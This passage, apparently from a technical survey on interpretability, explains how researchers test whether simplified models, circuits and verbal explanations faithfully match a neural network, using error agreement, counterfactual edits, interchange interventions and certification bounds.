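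These figures count only the questions that both models got wrong. The comparable figure for a surrogate is its error agreement divided by the share of the model's errors that the surrogate also gets wrong. If the model gets 100 questions wrong, and the surrogate also misses 40 of them and gives the same wrong answer on 24, the figure is 24% divided by 40%, or 60%. This is no better than the average pair of models on the four-option questions.

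In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) traced the overlap in image classifiers' errors to the images themselves. They tested eleven very different networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On 46.0% of the images, at least ten of the networks were right, and on 11.5%, at least ten were wrong. When the researchers removed both groups of images, kappa fell close to zero for many pairs of networks. Wrong labels accounted for only part of the effect.

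The method causes part of that fall. With only two networks, removing every image on which both were right or both were wrong would leave only disagreements. With eleven, the effect is weaker but in the same direction. Anyone who filters a test set by difficulty should therefore judge difficulty with networks other than the two being compared. A simpler remedy is to score a separately trained model of similar accuracy alongside the surrogate, and to credit the surrogate only with error agreement above that model's.

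The labels also need to be checked separately. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. If a network is 90% accurate on such data, up to six in ten of its "errors" could be due to wrong labels, and any competent system would make the same ones. Relabelling the inputs that the model gets wrong is usually manageable because there are few of them.

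A bias towards wrong answers can also inflate error agreement. The risk is greatest when there are only two candidate answers, because two systems that are both wrong must then give the same answer. A surrogate that always chose the incorrect answer would have an error agreement of 100%, though its correct agreement would be 0%. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this when they restored missing parts to a circuit that completes sentences with one of two names. They added a constant to the original circuit's score for the wrong name, chosen so that its correct agreement matched that of the repaired circuit. The biased circuit reproduced 20.4% of the model's errors and the repaired circuit 75.1%, so bias explains little of the improvement.

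### Near-ties and missing errors

Low error agreement can also mislead. A model's *margin*, the difference between its scores for its two leading candidate answers, tends to be small where the model errs, so even a slight inaccuracy in the surrogate can flip the answer. The surrogate will fail to reproduce many of the model's errors for this reason alone, but it will also fail to reproduce many of the right answers that the model gave by a small margin.

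Margin matching tests this explanation. Zhang and colleagues pair each error with an input that the model got right by nearly the same margin (within 0.1 on the scale of its raw scores), using no input twice, and compare the agreement rates of the two groups. For one circuit in the language model Llama-3.1 8B, correct agreement on science questions was 80.0% and error agreement was 54.9%. Among the matched inputs, correct agreement was only 46.7%, so the circuit did poorly on close calls in general and had no special difficulty with errors. For other circuits, the gap remained after matching. The method works only if enough matches exist, and on a subtraction task it kept only 20 of the model's 56 errors.

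If a model makes no errors on a task, there are none to compare, and a handful is little better. Zhang and colleagues left out two tasks on which the models had made seven and five errors. Researchers usually get more errors by making the inputs harder, as Geirhos and colleagues did by altering images. However, a model may process unusual inputs differently, so results on hard inputs support claims about ordinary ones only if the same mechanism handles both.

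### Why shared errors are necessary but not sufficient

If a surrogate computes the same quantities as the target model in the same way, through to the choice of answer, it must give the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. If its answers clearly differ from the model's and near-ties don't explain the difference, the claim that they share this mechanism is false. A less specific claim requires less agreement. For example, two programs that each keep a running parity bit may have different faults and err on different strings, but "accumulates parity one bit at a time" describes both. A researcher who claims only to explain how a model reaches its right answers also need not account for its mistakes, as long as the claim states that restriction.

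Matching errors do not show that two systems share a mechanism. The faulty running-bit program errs on the four strings that begin and end with 1. If the table program has misprints in exactly those four rows, error agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, but the table still computes no running parity. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point with Quicksort and Mergesort, which always return the same sorted list by different steps. A distilled student can also pick up its teacher's mistakes because they are among the outputs it learns to imitate. Adding a fifth bit to the string, or reversing the stored bit halfway through, would still distinguish the table from the running-bit program.

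## Comparing responses to changed inputs

Another test is to edit an input, as with the fifth bit in the parity example, then run both systems again and check whether the surrogate's output changes as the target model's does. Like the comparison of errors, this test needs only the systems' outputs.

### Counting matched changes

To measure *counterfactual agreement*, researchers give two systems pairs of inputs, an original and an edited version, and compare how their answers change. The simplest approach is to use only pairs where both systems gave the same answer to the original, and to report how many pairs this leaves out. The systems then agree on a pair if neither changes its answer or both change to the same new one.

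The overall agreement rate can mislead when most edits leave the model's answer unchanged. Suppose the model changes its answer on 100 of 1,000 pairs. A surrogate that never changes its answer agrees with the model on 90% of the pairs but misses every change. Another surrogate reproduces 80 of the 100 changes but also changes its answer on 100 of the other 900 pairs, so it agrees on only 88%.

| Agreement on | Surrogate that never changes | Surrogate that follows most changes |
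|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 pairs | 90% | 88% |
| The 100 pairs on which the model changes | 0% | 80% |
| The 900 pairs on which it does not | 100% | 89% |

The surrogate that ignores the edits scores higher on the overall figure, so reports should also give the other two figures. Neither of those is enough alone. For example, on yes-or-no questions, a surrogate that switched its answer after every edit would match all 100 of the model's changes.

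An edit can move a model's probability for "yes" from 95% to 55% without changing its answer, so where probabilities are available, it is better to compare how far they move. When a model samples its answers, some answers change by chance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, drew 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They counted an edit as effective if it moved the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved the rate by at most 15.

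### Choosing the edits

Some edits change the correct answer, such as swapping the two names in an indirect-object sentence. A competent model and any competent surrogate will both change their answers, so agreement on these pairs of inputs mostly shows that both can do the task. The informative pairs are the ones where the model should change its answer but does not.

Changing an input without changing the correct answer can expose cues that a model uses but shouldn't. Karvonen and colleagues had the language model Gemma-3-27B explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function adds its second argument to a random whole number smaller than its first, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, claiming for instance that it ran from 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the arguments a and b, leaving the arithmetic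 the same, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names had caused the error. A surrogate that always misreads such functions would match the model's error on the original script, but testing it on the renamed script would show that it still makes the error when the model rarely does.

Deleting parts of an input shows which parts an answer depends on, and it does not require knowing the correct answer to the shortened input. However, the shortened input may be unlike any text the model normally receives, so the model may be responding to the unusual text as well as to the missing information. Also, if two sentences each support the answer, deleting either one may change little, even though the answer depends on the pair.

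Testing a surrogate on inputs unlike the data used to fit it can show whether it matches the model generally or only on familiar data. The most useful inputs are those on which rival mechanisms would give different answers. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to judge whether sequences of brackets were valid. Every training sequence either satisfied two rules or broke both. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar sequences, so any two of them agreed on at least 98%.

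Li and colleagues then used 1,000 sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an impossible order, such as "))((". Some networks accepted nearly all of these sequences, following the counting rule, and others rejected nearly all of them, following the nesting rule. A small group of networks judged the sequences by the first bracket alone. These networks could not have relied on that shortcut for familiar sequences, because it mislabels half of the invalid ones. On familiar data, any of the networks would have seemed an excellent surrogate for any other.

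### When models agree on answers but not on evidence

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven language models by deleting sentences: four sizes of Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), four Llama models (8 billion parameters and up), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They examined the internals of five of these, the Qwen models and the smallest Llama.

They expressed a model's preference on a true-or-false question as its log-odds, ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false). The effect of a deletion, Δℓ, is the log-odds with the full prompt minus the log-odds with the shortened one. It depends on how the deletion moves the model's final internal state:

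Δℓ = (length of the movement) × (length of *v*) × (cosine of the angle between the movement and *v*),

where *v* is the direction in which "true" gains on "false". A large movement at right angles to *v* has no effect on the preference.

Chlenski and colleagues compared pairs of models on each of these quantities using r², the share of variation in one model's values that the other model's values account for. The table gives the median r² across pairs on the BoolQ questions. The first two rows cover all eleven models, and the remaining rows cover only the five with accessible internals.

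| What the measure compares | Deleting sentences | Deleting single words |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences (prediction fidelity) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Effects of deletions on preferences (attribution fidelity) | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Length of the internal movement | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Alignment of the movement with *v* | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Average attention to each part of the prompt | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Deleting a sentence moves the models' internal states by similar amounts, but how far the movement favours either answer is much less consistent between models. The size of the movement, like attention patterns, is a poor guide to what drives the answers. Its size in one model accounted for a median of only 11% of the variation in another model's deletion effects.

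Even closely related models matched better on preferences than on deletion effects. Qwen 7B and Qwen 14B had an r² of 0.80 for preferences and 0.56 for deletion effects. The closest pair, two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, had r² values of 0.96 and 0.83. Across BoolQ and the study's other benchmarks, preferences matched better than deletion effects in 360 of 385 comparisons.

Separating the BoolQ questions by correct answer largely closes the gap between preferences and deletion effects. Where the answer was "true", the median r² was 0.50 for preferences and 0.43 for deletion effects. Where it was "false", the medians were 0.41 and 0.43. On questions that both models got right, deletion effects had the higher medians, with 0.56 against 0.21 for "true" and 0.51 against 0.20 for "false". This reversal is partly a selection effect, because keeping only right answers removes much of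 the variation in preferences and so lowers their r².

The claim that models agree more on answers than on reasons therefore depends on how one groups the questions. The finding that they differ considerably in which sentences affect them is more secure. The median for deletion effects is 0.45, well below the ceiling of at least 0.913 that the researchers estimated by resampling, but also well above the 0.175 they obtained from shuffled effects.

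An r² cannot replace a count of matched changes. It would equal 1 for a surrogate whose preference always moved half as far as the model's, or equally far in the opposite direction.

Results differ widely between prompts, which the medians don't show. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 14B to identify the sentence in each passage that mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for a simple word-overlap baseline. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Its overall confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts on which it was a good guide to GPT-4o.

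### Simplified models on new data

An earlier paper, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023), tested whether surrogates might match a network only on familiar data. It used small networks trained to complete sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The researchers simplified the second layer of each network by keeping only a few dimensions of the vectors that determine where it attends. They then counted how often the simplified and original networks made the same prediction.

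Networks simplified to as few as four dimensions agreed with the originals nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the originals were still almost always right, but the simplified networks often gave different answers. Another simplification, which directed all attention to the highest-scoring position, matched the originals on new patterns but not on deeper nesting, where the originals were about 75% accurate and the simplified networks slightly better. A researcher relying on the first simplification would therefore have underestimated how well the original networks generalise, and one relying on the second would have overestimated it.

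When the original network and a simplified version with eight dimensions made mistakes at depths seen in training, both tended to attend to brackets two levels too high or too low. But at depths of 11 and 12, deeper than any in training, the original often succeeded where the simplified version failed. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplification keeps the features that vary most in the data used to build it, and may lose weaker features that matter on harder inputs.

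They found a similar gap in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. On characters that the original network predicted correctly, the simplified networks agreed with it less often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. Agreement fell most on words that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head, which seemed to copy such words, reduced agreement on them to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so testing on new data does not always reveal what a simplification changed.

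Later work has found the same problem in circuits. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks. They searched for a circuit on one variant of a task and tested it on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one task, the prompt listed objects in boxes and asked what a particular box contained. A circuit in Qwen2.5-7B had a faithfulness ratio of 0.93 when the question was about the first object, but 0.27 when it was about the eighth.

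Rai and colleagues take such failures as evidence that a model can use several mechanisms for one task. But each circuit kept only the 5% of connections with the highest scores, so some may have failed because they omitted parts of a shared mechanism. The overlap between circuits' connections gives limited help in choosing between these explanations, because the median was only a little lower for pairs that transferred in neither direction (0.45) than for pairs that transferred in both (0.54).

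In a separate experiment, Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on a dataset that was half addition and half questions about boxes. The circuit had ratios of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as those of circuits found on each task alone. Yet the circuit found on addition alone had a ratio of −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone had a ratio of 0.12 on addition. A circuit can therefore have a high ratio on a mixed dataset even when it contains two mechanisms.

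### Whether an explanation helps to predict answers

An explanation in words produces no answers to compare directly with the target model's. But an observer can use it to predict the model's answers, so the observer and the explanation together serve as a surrogate. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a test in two phases. The observer first sees an input, the model's answer and a changed input, and predicts the model's answer to the changed input. The observer then predicts it again after seeing the explanation. Without the first phase, the test would credit the explanation for answers that the observer could have guessed anyway.

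Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest one possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

"Accuracy" here means the share of the model's answers that the observer predicts correctly. If an explanation raises it from 80% to 86%, the normalised gain is 6/20, or 30%.

They applied the test to 18 language models that explained their own answers to questions from seven datasets. For one dataset, the models judged from a short description whether a patient had heart disease. The changed inputs came from the same datasets and differed from the originals in at most two features, which kept them realistic and close enough for the explanation to apply. Five language models, including some of the 18, served as observers.

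Every model's explanations helped, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. That share varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. A model that sometimes answers the same question differently cannot score 100%. The maximum for Qwen3-32B was about 78%, and its measured score was 36%. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a two-phase test with both people and language models as observers, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive.

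Despite the average gain, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A model following only that principle would have gone straight on both times, so the principle cannot be the whole reason for the first answer.

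Explanations drawn from a model's internals have done worse on a similar test. Karvonen and colleagues asked an observer, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour. The observer could consult a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, or one of two systems trained to describe activations in words. None of these tools helped it predict better than it did from the transcript alone. Their outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit altered and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's outputs explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

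The tools' descriptions did not help the observer work out what causes what, though they may still describe accurately what the activations contain. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide a quirk, where the quirk often stood out because nothing in the prompt explained it.

The two studies' results are compatible, although they also appear to disagree about whether a model has special knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from an outside model that had given the same answer, the normalised gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of edits, and found that a model could predict another model's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own when both were trained on that behaviour. The outside models in the first study had no such training,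 which could account for the difference. A model's advantage in explaining itself may therefore come from knowing how it tends to behave, which an outside model can learn, so the advantage is weak evidence that the explanation describes the model's internal steps.

### Whether a wrong mechanism matters if the predictions are right

A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to several later layers at once, can reproduce a network's outputs while skipping a step of its computation. Researchers disagree about whether such a mistake matters in itself. Some care only if it leads to wrong predictions about the network's behaviour on new inputs. Others reply that two systems can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. For example, a program that multiplies by repeated addition always gives the same product as one that uses long multiplication.

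The second group is right about the meaning of "mechanism", because the two programs compute different intermediate quantities. The experiments by Li and colleagues show that a wrong causal account of a trained network can also predict its behaviour correctly. Some networks had attention heads that tracked misplaced brackets on familiar sequences, and these networks usually followed the nesting rule on new ones. To test whether the heads carry out the rule, the researchers forced the networks to spread their attention evenly. Networks with one type of head then followed the rule less often, as expected. Networks with the other type followed it more often, so those heads had been making the networks less likely to follow the rule, even though their presence predicted that the networks would follow it.

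The first group's position is more persuasive as advice about testing, since different mechanisms often give different answers on some inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses two accounts of how a translation model handles gender. In one, the model uses a person's profession as a proxy for gender, and in the other it uses gender directly. Both accounts are reproducible, and we can decide between them only by testing their different predictions about unfamiliar data.

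Nobody can test every new input, but the mechanism is useful evidence of how a model will handle the untested ones. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) identified internal variables that Llama-3-8B-Instruct used to answer familiar inputs correctly. They altered the inputs in ways that should not matter, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs or adding typing errors. To predict whether the model would be right on an altered input, they copied a variable's value from that input into familiar ones and checked whether the output changed as it should.

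This method gave the best predictions in eight of ten altered settings. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. This method scored 13.84% higher on average than earlier methods, which used the model's confidence or activations chosen without regard to their causal role. The method predicts only whether the model will be right, so it does not test whether a surrogate would give the same wrong answer.

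Knowing a mechanism is useful in this way only if the mechanism still operates on the new inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) warns that a variable found on a narrow set of inputs may exist only there, and that this risk grows as search methods become more powerful. In the bracket networks, spreading attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones.

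A surrogate used only to forecast the answers of a network that nobody will modify can have the wrong mechanism, as long as it predicts well on the inputs the network will receive. Anyone who plans to change the network's internals also needs the surrogate to have the right mechanism, because two systems that give identical answers can respond differently to the same change.

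## Comparing the effects of internal interventions

To measure *intervention consistency*, a researcher changes an internal state in one system, makes the matching change in the other, and checks whether the outputs change alike. Often the first system is a network and the second is an algorithm proposed to explain it, so the test is whether the network's outputs change as the algorithm predicts.

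### Swapping one stored bit

An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, a *base* and a *donor*. The system processes the base, but at one point a chosen state takes the value it has when the system processes the donor. In the running-bit parity program, let the base be 0110 and the donor 1100, and swap the bit stored after two positions:

1. Run the program on the donor. After reading 11, it holds a 0.
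2. Run it on the base. After reading 01, it holds a 1.
3. Replace that 1 with the donor's 0.
4. Let the program read the rest of the base, 10. The bit flips to 1 and stays there, so the output is 1.

Without the swap, the output is 0 because 0110 contains two ones. The donor's answer is also 0, so the swap can't have produced the 1 by copying the donor's final answer. The 1 is the parity of the donor's first half followed by the base's second half, which only a system that combines the two halves would compute.

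The table program has no such bit. It stores a copy of the first two input bits, which could pass a loosely specified test, but the explanation requires a state that holds only their parity.

When the first halves of the base and donor have the same parity, the algorithm predicts that the swap won't change the output, so the swap can't distinguish the right site from one with no influence on the output. The parities match in 128 of the 256 possible pairs of four-bit strings, so swaps at a site with no influence would still agree with the prediction half the time.

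### Interchange intervention accuracy and causal abstraction

The usual score for such tests is *interchange intervention accuracy*, which *PLOT* (2026) defines as the fraction of base–donor pairs on which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. A useless site scores 50% for the parity program, so a report should state the score of a useless site or use only pairs for which the algorithm predicts a change.

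The score measures how close an algorithm comes to being a *causal abstraction* of the network. An algorithm is a causal abstraction if the network's states can be translated into the algorithm's variables in a way that preserves the effects of interventions. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the change and then making it in the algorithm.

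*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates this with an algorithm that takes four bits in two pairs. One variable, B1, is 1 if the first two bits match, and another, B2, is 1 if the last two match. The output is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. (This happens exactly when the string contains an even number of ones, so the algorithm computes the opposite of parity, and does so in pairs instead of from left to right.)

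The network in the example has two hidden layers of four units. The first two units in the first layer compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if the first two bits match, and exactly one is 1 if they don't, so B1 corresponds to whether the two units are equal. Neither unit is enough alone. If the base begins with 00 and the donor with 01, swapping only the first unit changes nothing, although B1 should go from 1 to 0 under the algorithm. Swapping both units gives the expected result. The second hidden layer corresponds to no variable in the algorithm, which is allowed because an abstraction may leave out detail.

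Interchange intervention accuracy compares the network's answers with those of the algorithm, which usually solves the task perfectly. The network's mistakes therefore lower the score even if the researcher has found the correct state. Researchers often avoid this by using only inputs that the network answers correctly. The resulting score supports a claim about how the network reaches right answers, but not about how it makes errors.

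### Learning which direction to swap

In trained networks, a variable rarely has units to itself. *Distributed Alignment Search* (DAS) therefore looks for a direction, or a small set of directions, in the space of activations. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, describe the method, which they developed. For a single direction *v* of length 1, the swap is

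new activation = base + (donor · v − base · v) v.

The activation takes the donor's value along *v* and keeps the base's values in every direction perpendicular to *v*. DAS starts with an arbitrary *v* and adjusts it by gradient descent until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher repeats the search at each candidate layer and text position, then scores the best result on pairs not used in the search. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), DAS made interchange interventions practical beyond small, controlled settings.

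An average score doesn't show which inputs the explanation covers. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) addresses this by swapping internal states between every pair of inputs in a sample, in both directions. It links two inputs if both swaps give the output the algorithm predicts. The algorithm explains the inputs in a fully linked group, and the rest need a different or more detailed account.

DAS also requires a list of what the network should answer after the swap for every pair of prompts. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) replaces this list with a rule. The investigator lists the variable's possible answers and specifies how to pick the right one after each swap. The method did about as well as the standard approach on the MIB benchmark. On science questions, it had no access to the correct answers, but it followed the model's own answers better than a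 subspace trained on the correct ones. A search that rewards correct answers can find a direction that makes the network answer correctly but that the network does not normally use.

### Equal accuracy, different components

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents two systems that no amount of input–output data collected at a fixed delay can distinguish. One is a recurrent network of four units, each computing the parity of the other three. The other is a feed-forward chain in which each unit copies the one before it. Both make random errors. In each system, the experimenter sets the first unit and reads the output two steps later.

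The systems match because of a cancellation in the recurrent network. After two steps, the network's first unit holds the parity of the values that the other three units had after the first step. Each of those values was the parity of three units' original values. Every original value except the first unit's appears twice and cancels out, leaving only that one. At the error rates that He and colleagues chose, both systems return the input bit about 58% of the time. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right system after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

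Trained networks differ in less contrived ways. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report the running parity of six-bit sequences, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then performed the parity swap after three bits, giving some hidden units the donor's values while the others kept the base's, and had the network read the remaining three bits. A set of units counted as carrying the parity if swapping it produced the predicted output in more than 90% of the 512 combinations. The smallest such set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

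The same variation appears in language models. Pythia-160m has 144 attention heads, and its developers have released ten training runs that differ only in their random seed. He and colleagues gave each run pairs of indirect-object prompts that differed in which name was repeated. At the last word of one prompt, they replaced the outputs of chosen heads with those heads' outputs on the other, "donor" prompt. They counted a success if the model then preferred the donor prompt's answer. All ten runs were 91% to 99% accurate on the task.

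| Smallest set of heads that succeeds on more than 90% of pairs | Training runs |
|---|---|
| One head | 2 |
| Two heads | 4 |
| Three heads | 3 |
| Five heads (smallest set found) | 1 |

In the last run, the researchers ruled out every individual head and every pair, but not every set of three or four. The best single head succeeded on 99.4% of pairs in one run and 23.6% in another. The best head's success rate can also change during training while accuracy hardly changes. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, but that rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest set of heads the researchers found changed size twelve times between successive checkpoints.

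These results show that accuracy doesn't determine which components carry a variable, or how many. The networks may still use the same algorithm, since different sets of components can carry out the same computation. For example, a recurrent network that spreads the running parity over two units and one that spreads it over four both fit the description "accumulates parity one bit at a time". The language-model test is weaker than the parity test because its predicted output is always the donor's own answer. Heads that only relay a finished answer therefore succeed, and the test doesn't show how the model worked out that answer.

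*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) tested image networks that made no errors on held-out images of the usual kind. The intended explanation was that the networks recognised digits by shape. But when the researchers intervened on one variable at a time, the networks' outputs did not match that explanation 50% of the time, because the networks had learned to use colour.

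### What it costs to certify a claim

There are too many possible prompts to test them all, so a success rate after swaps is always an estimate. He and colleagues worked out how many swaps it takes to establish a claim such as "some set of at most two heads succeeds more than 90% of the time" with a stated risk of error. For a single candidate set with a true success rate *p*, a threshold *t*, and an accepted risk α of asserting a false claim, their lower bound becomes

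average number of swaps ≥ ln(1/α) / D, where D = p ln(p/t) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − t)).

*D* measures how much evidence the average swap provides that the rate is *p* and not *t*. When the two are close, *D* is roughly (p − t)² / 2t(1 − t). Halving the gap therefore quarters the evidence per swap and quadruples the cost. With a threshold of 90% and a risk of 5%, the formula gives these minimum costs:

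| True success rate | Gap to threshold | Minimum swaps, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 4 points | about 290 |
| 92% | 2 points | about 1,260 |
| 91% | 1 point | about 5,230 |
| 90.5% | 0.5 points | about 21,200 |

The inverse-square rule reflects ordinary sampling error, which shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. In simulated audits of the Pythia runs, the median effort required was 2.3 times the lower bound. A few claims required far more effort than the rest. When He and colleagues added up the lower bounds, the most demanding 1% of claims accounted for 54% of the total.

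The wording of a claim also affects how much testing it needs. One successful set is enough to establish that "at most three heads suffice", but to show that no smaller set suffices, researchers must rule out every smaller set. In seven larger language models, testing all single heads took about 1,000 swaps, and testing all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. Researchers can estimate the amount of testing in advance from a small pilot. In those models, He and colleagues registered a prediction of how much testing each "at most" claim would need before they tested it. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and the amount of testing fell within the predicted range for 89% of them.

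The more common practice is to try every candidate set on the same batch of prompts and accept the claim if any set clears the threshold. In six models of the GPT-2 type, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, this procedure accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Sampling error is enough to explain the 38%. If the best set's true success rate is 89.5%, it will succeed on at least 91 of 100 random prompts about 39% of the time. Trying more sets near the threshold adds more chances of a false success.

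With 100 prompts, the Pythia runs gave the same figure of 38%, this time for claims false by up to two points. The certificates that He and colleagues propose avoid the problem by continuing the audit until the evidence for the claim reaches a preset level, which is 20 to 1 for a risk of 5%. In audits of all the false claims about the Pythia runs, the certificates accepted the claim about 0.1% of the time.

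### When several explanations pass

More data reduces sampling error, but it can't distinguish two explanations that both have a true score of 100%. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found 85 different circuits that perfectly reproduced the answers of a single small network. The network computed whether exactly one of two bits is 1 (the XOR function). It had only two hidden layers of three units, so they could check candidate explanations exhaustively.

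They also tested two algorithms with interchange interventions. The first checks whether at least one bit is 1 and whether at least one bit is 0, and requires both to be true. The second checks whether only the first bit is 1 and whether only the second bit is 1, and requires just one to be true. These are different mechanisms by the definition used here. The first algorithm has the same intermediate values for 01 and 10 but different ones for 00 and 11, while the second has the same values for 00 and 11 but different ones for 01 and 10. Yet both achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy, under a total of 159 different mappings onto the network's units.

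Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique, or whether it is enough that they support prediction and control. The weaker standard is reasonable for some purposes, but under it a perfect score supports only the claim that an algorithm is one valid description of the network, not that the network uses this algorithm rather than its rival.

Some of the ambiguity comes from the freedom to choose what counts as a variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a system that computes its answer, D2, from all four bits in a single step. It also computes D1, which records whether the first two bits match, but nothing else depends on D1. If we define B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 whenever D1 and D2 are equal, the system translates exactly into the algorithm that works in pairs. Changing B1 while holding B2 fixed then means changing D1 and D2 together,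 so B1 appears to affect the answer even though D1 has no effect on D2.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. If the mapping between activations and variables can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under interchange interventions. The proof makes four further assumptions:

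- There are countably many inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The second assumption means that each activation identifies its input, so a mapping can compute the correct value of any variable in the algorithm. The third means that, after a swap, the mapping can always produce an activation that gives the required answer. In effect, the mapping carries out the algorithm and the network only supplies the output.

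Their experiments found such mappings in practice. They used a flexible neural network as the mapping and aligned an algorithm for the indirect-object task with Pythia models that had random weights. The alignment was perfect at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters, although untrained models cannot do the task and the two smallest sizes never learn it. The largest model began to learn the task only at about step 3,000 of training, but the most flexible mapping scored nearly 100% at every stage.

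### Restricting the mapping and testing it

One reply is to restrict the mapping to rotations, as standard DAS does. A rotation of the activation space cannot carry out an algorithm by itself. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used rotations on the same Pythia model, the score rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did. This favours rotations, but the researchers say they cannot formally justify preferring them. If a network stores a variable in a non-linear form, a rotation will miss it. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn some of the task.

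Testing on new pairs is another safeguard, but its value depends on how the new pairs differ from the old ones. The flexible mappings for the indirect-object task did well on unseen prompts that used familiar names, but accuracy was low when Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for the search and the test. The mapping had learned something specific to the names, whereas a real variable for sentence structure should work for any name. By contrast, Wu and colleagues report accuracies of about 85% for DAS on Alpaca, a language model with billions of parameters, even on inputs well outside the range used in the search.

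Untrained networks provide a baseline. A network with random weights has not learned any algorithm, so any score a search achieves on it comes from the mapping and the task. In a test that replaced the bits in the paired algorithm with lists of four numbers, the most flexible mapping scored over 80% on untrained networks. A score of 85% on a trained network would therefore be weak evidence of a matching mechanism if it came from the same kind of mapping. The comparison is fair only if both searches use the same class of mapping, number of dimensions and amount of data.

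### Swaps that open a dormant route

Even a restricted mapping can mislead, because a swap may put the network into a state it never reaches on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that has three hidden units and copies its input, *x*. The hidden activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. The third unit does the copying. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

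Suppose the base is 1 and the donor is 5. Swapping the third unit changes the output to 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units also gives 5. The base's activations are (1, 0, 1) and the donor's are (5, 0, 5), so this swap produces (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The information comes from the first unit and reaches the output through the second, while the third unit, which normally determines the output, still holds the base's value.

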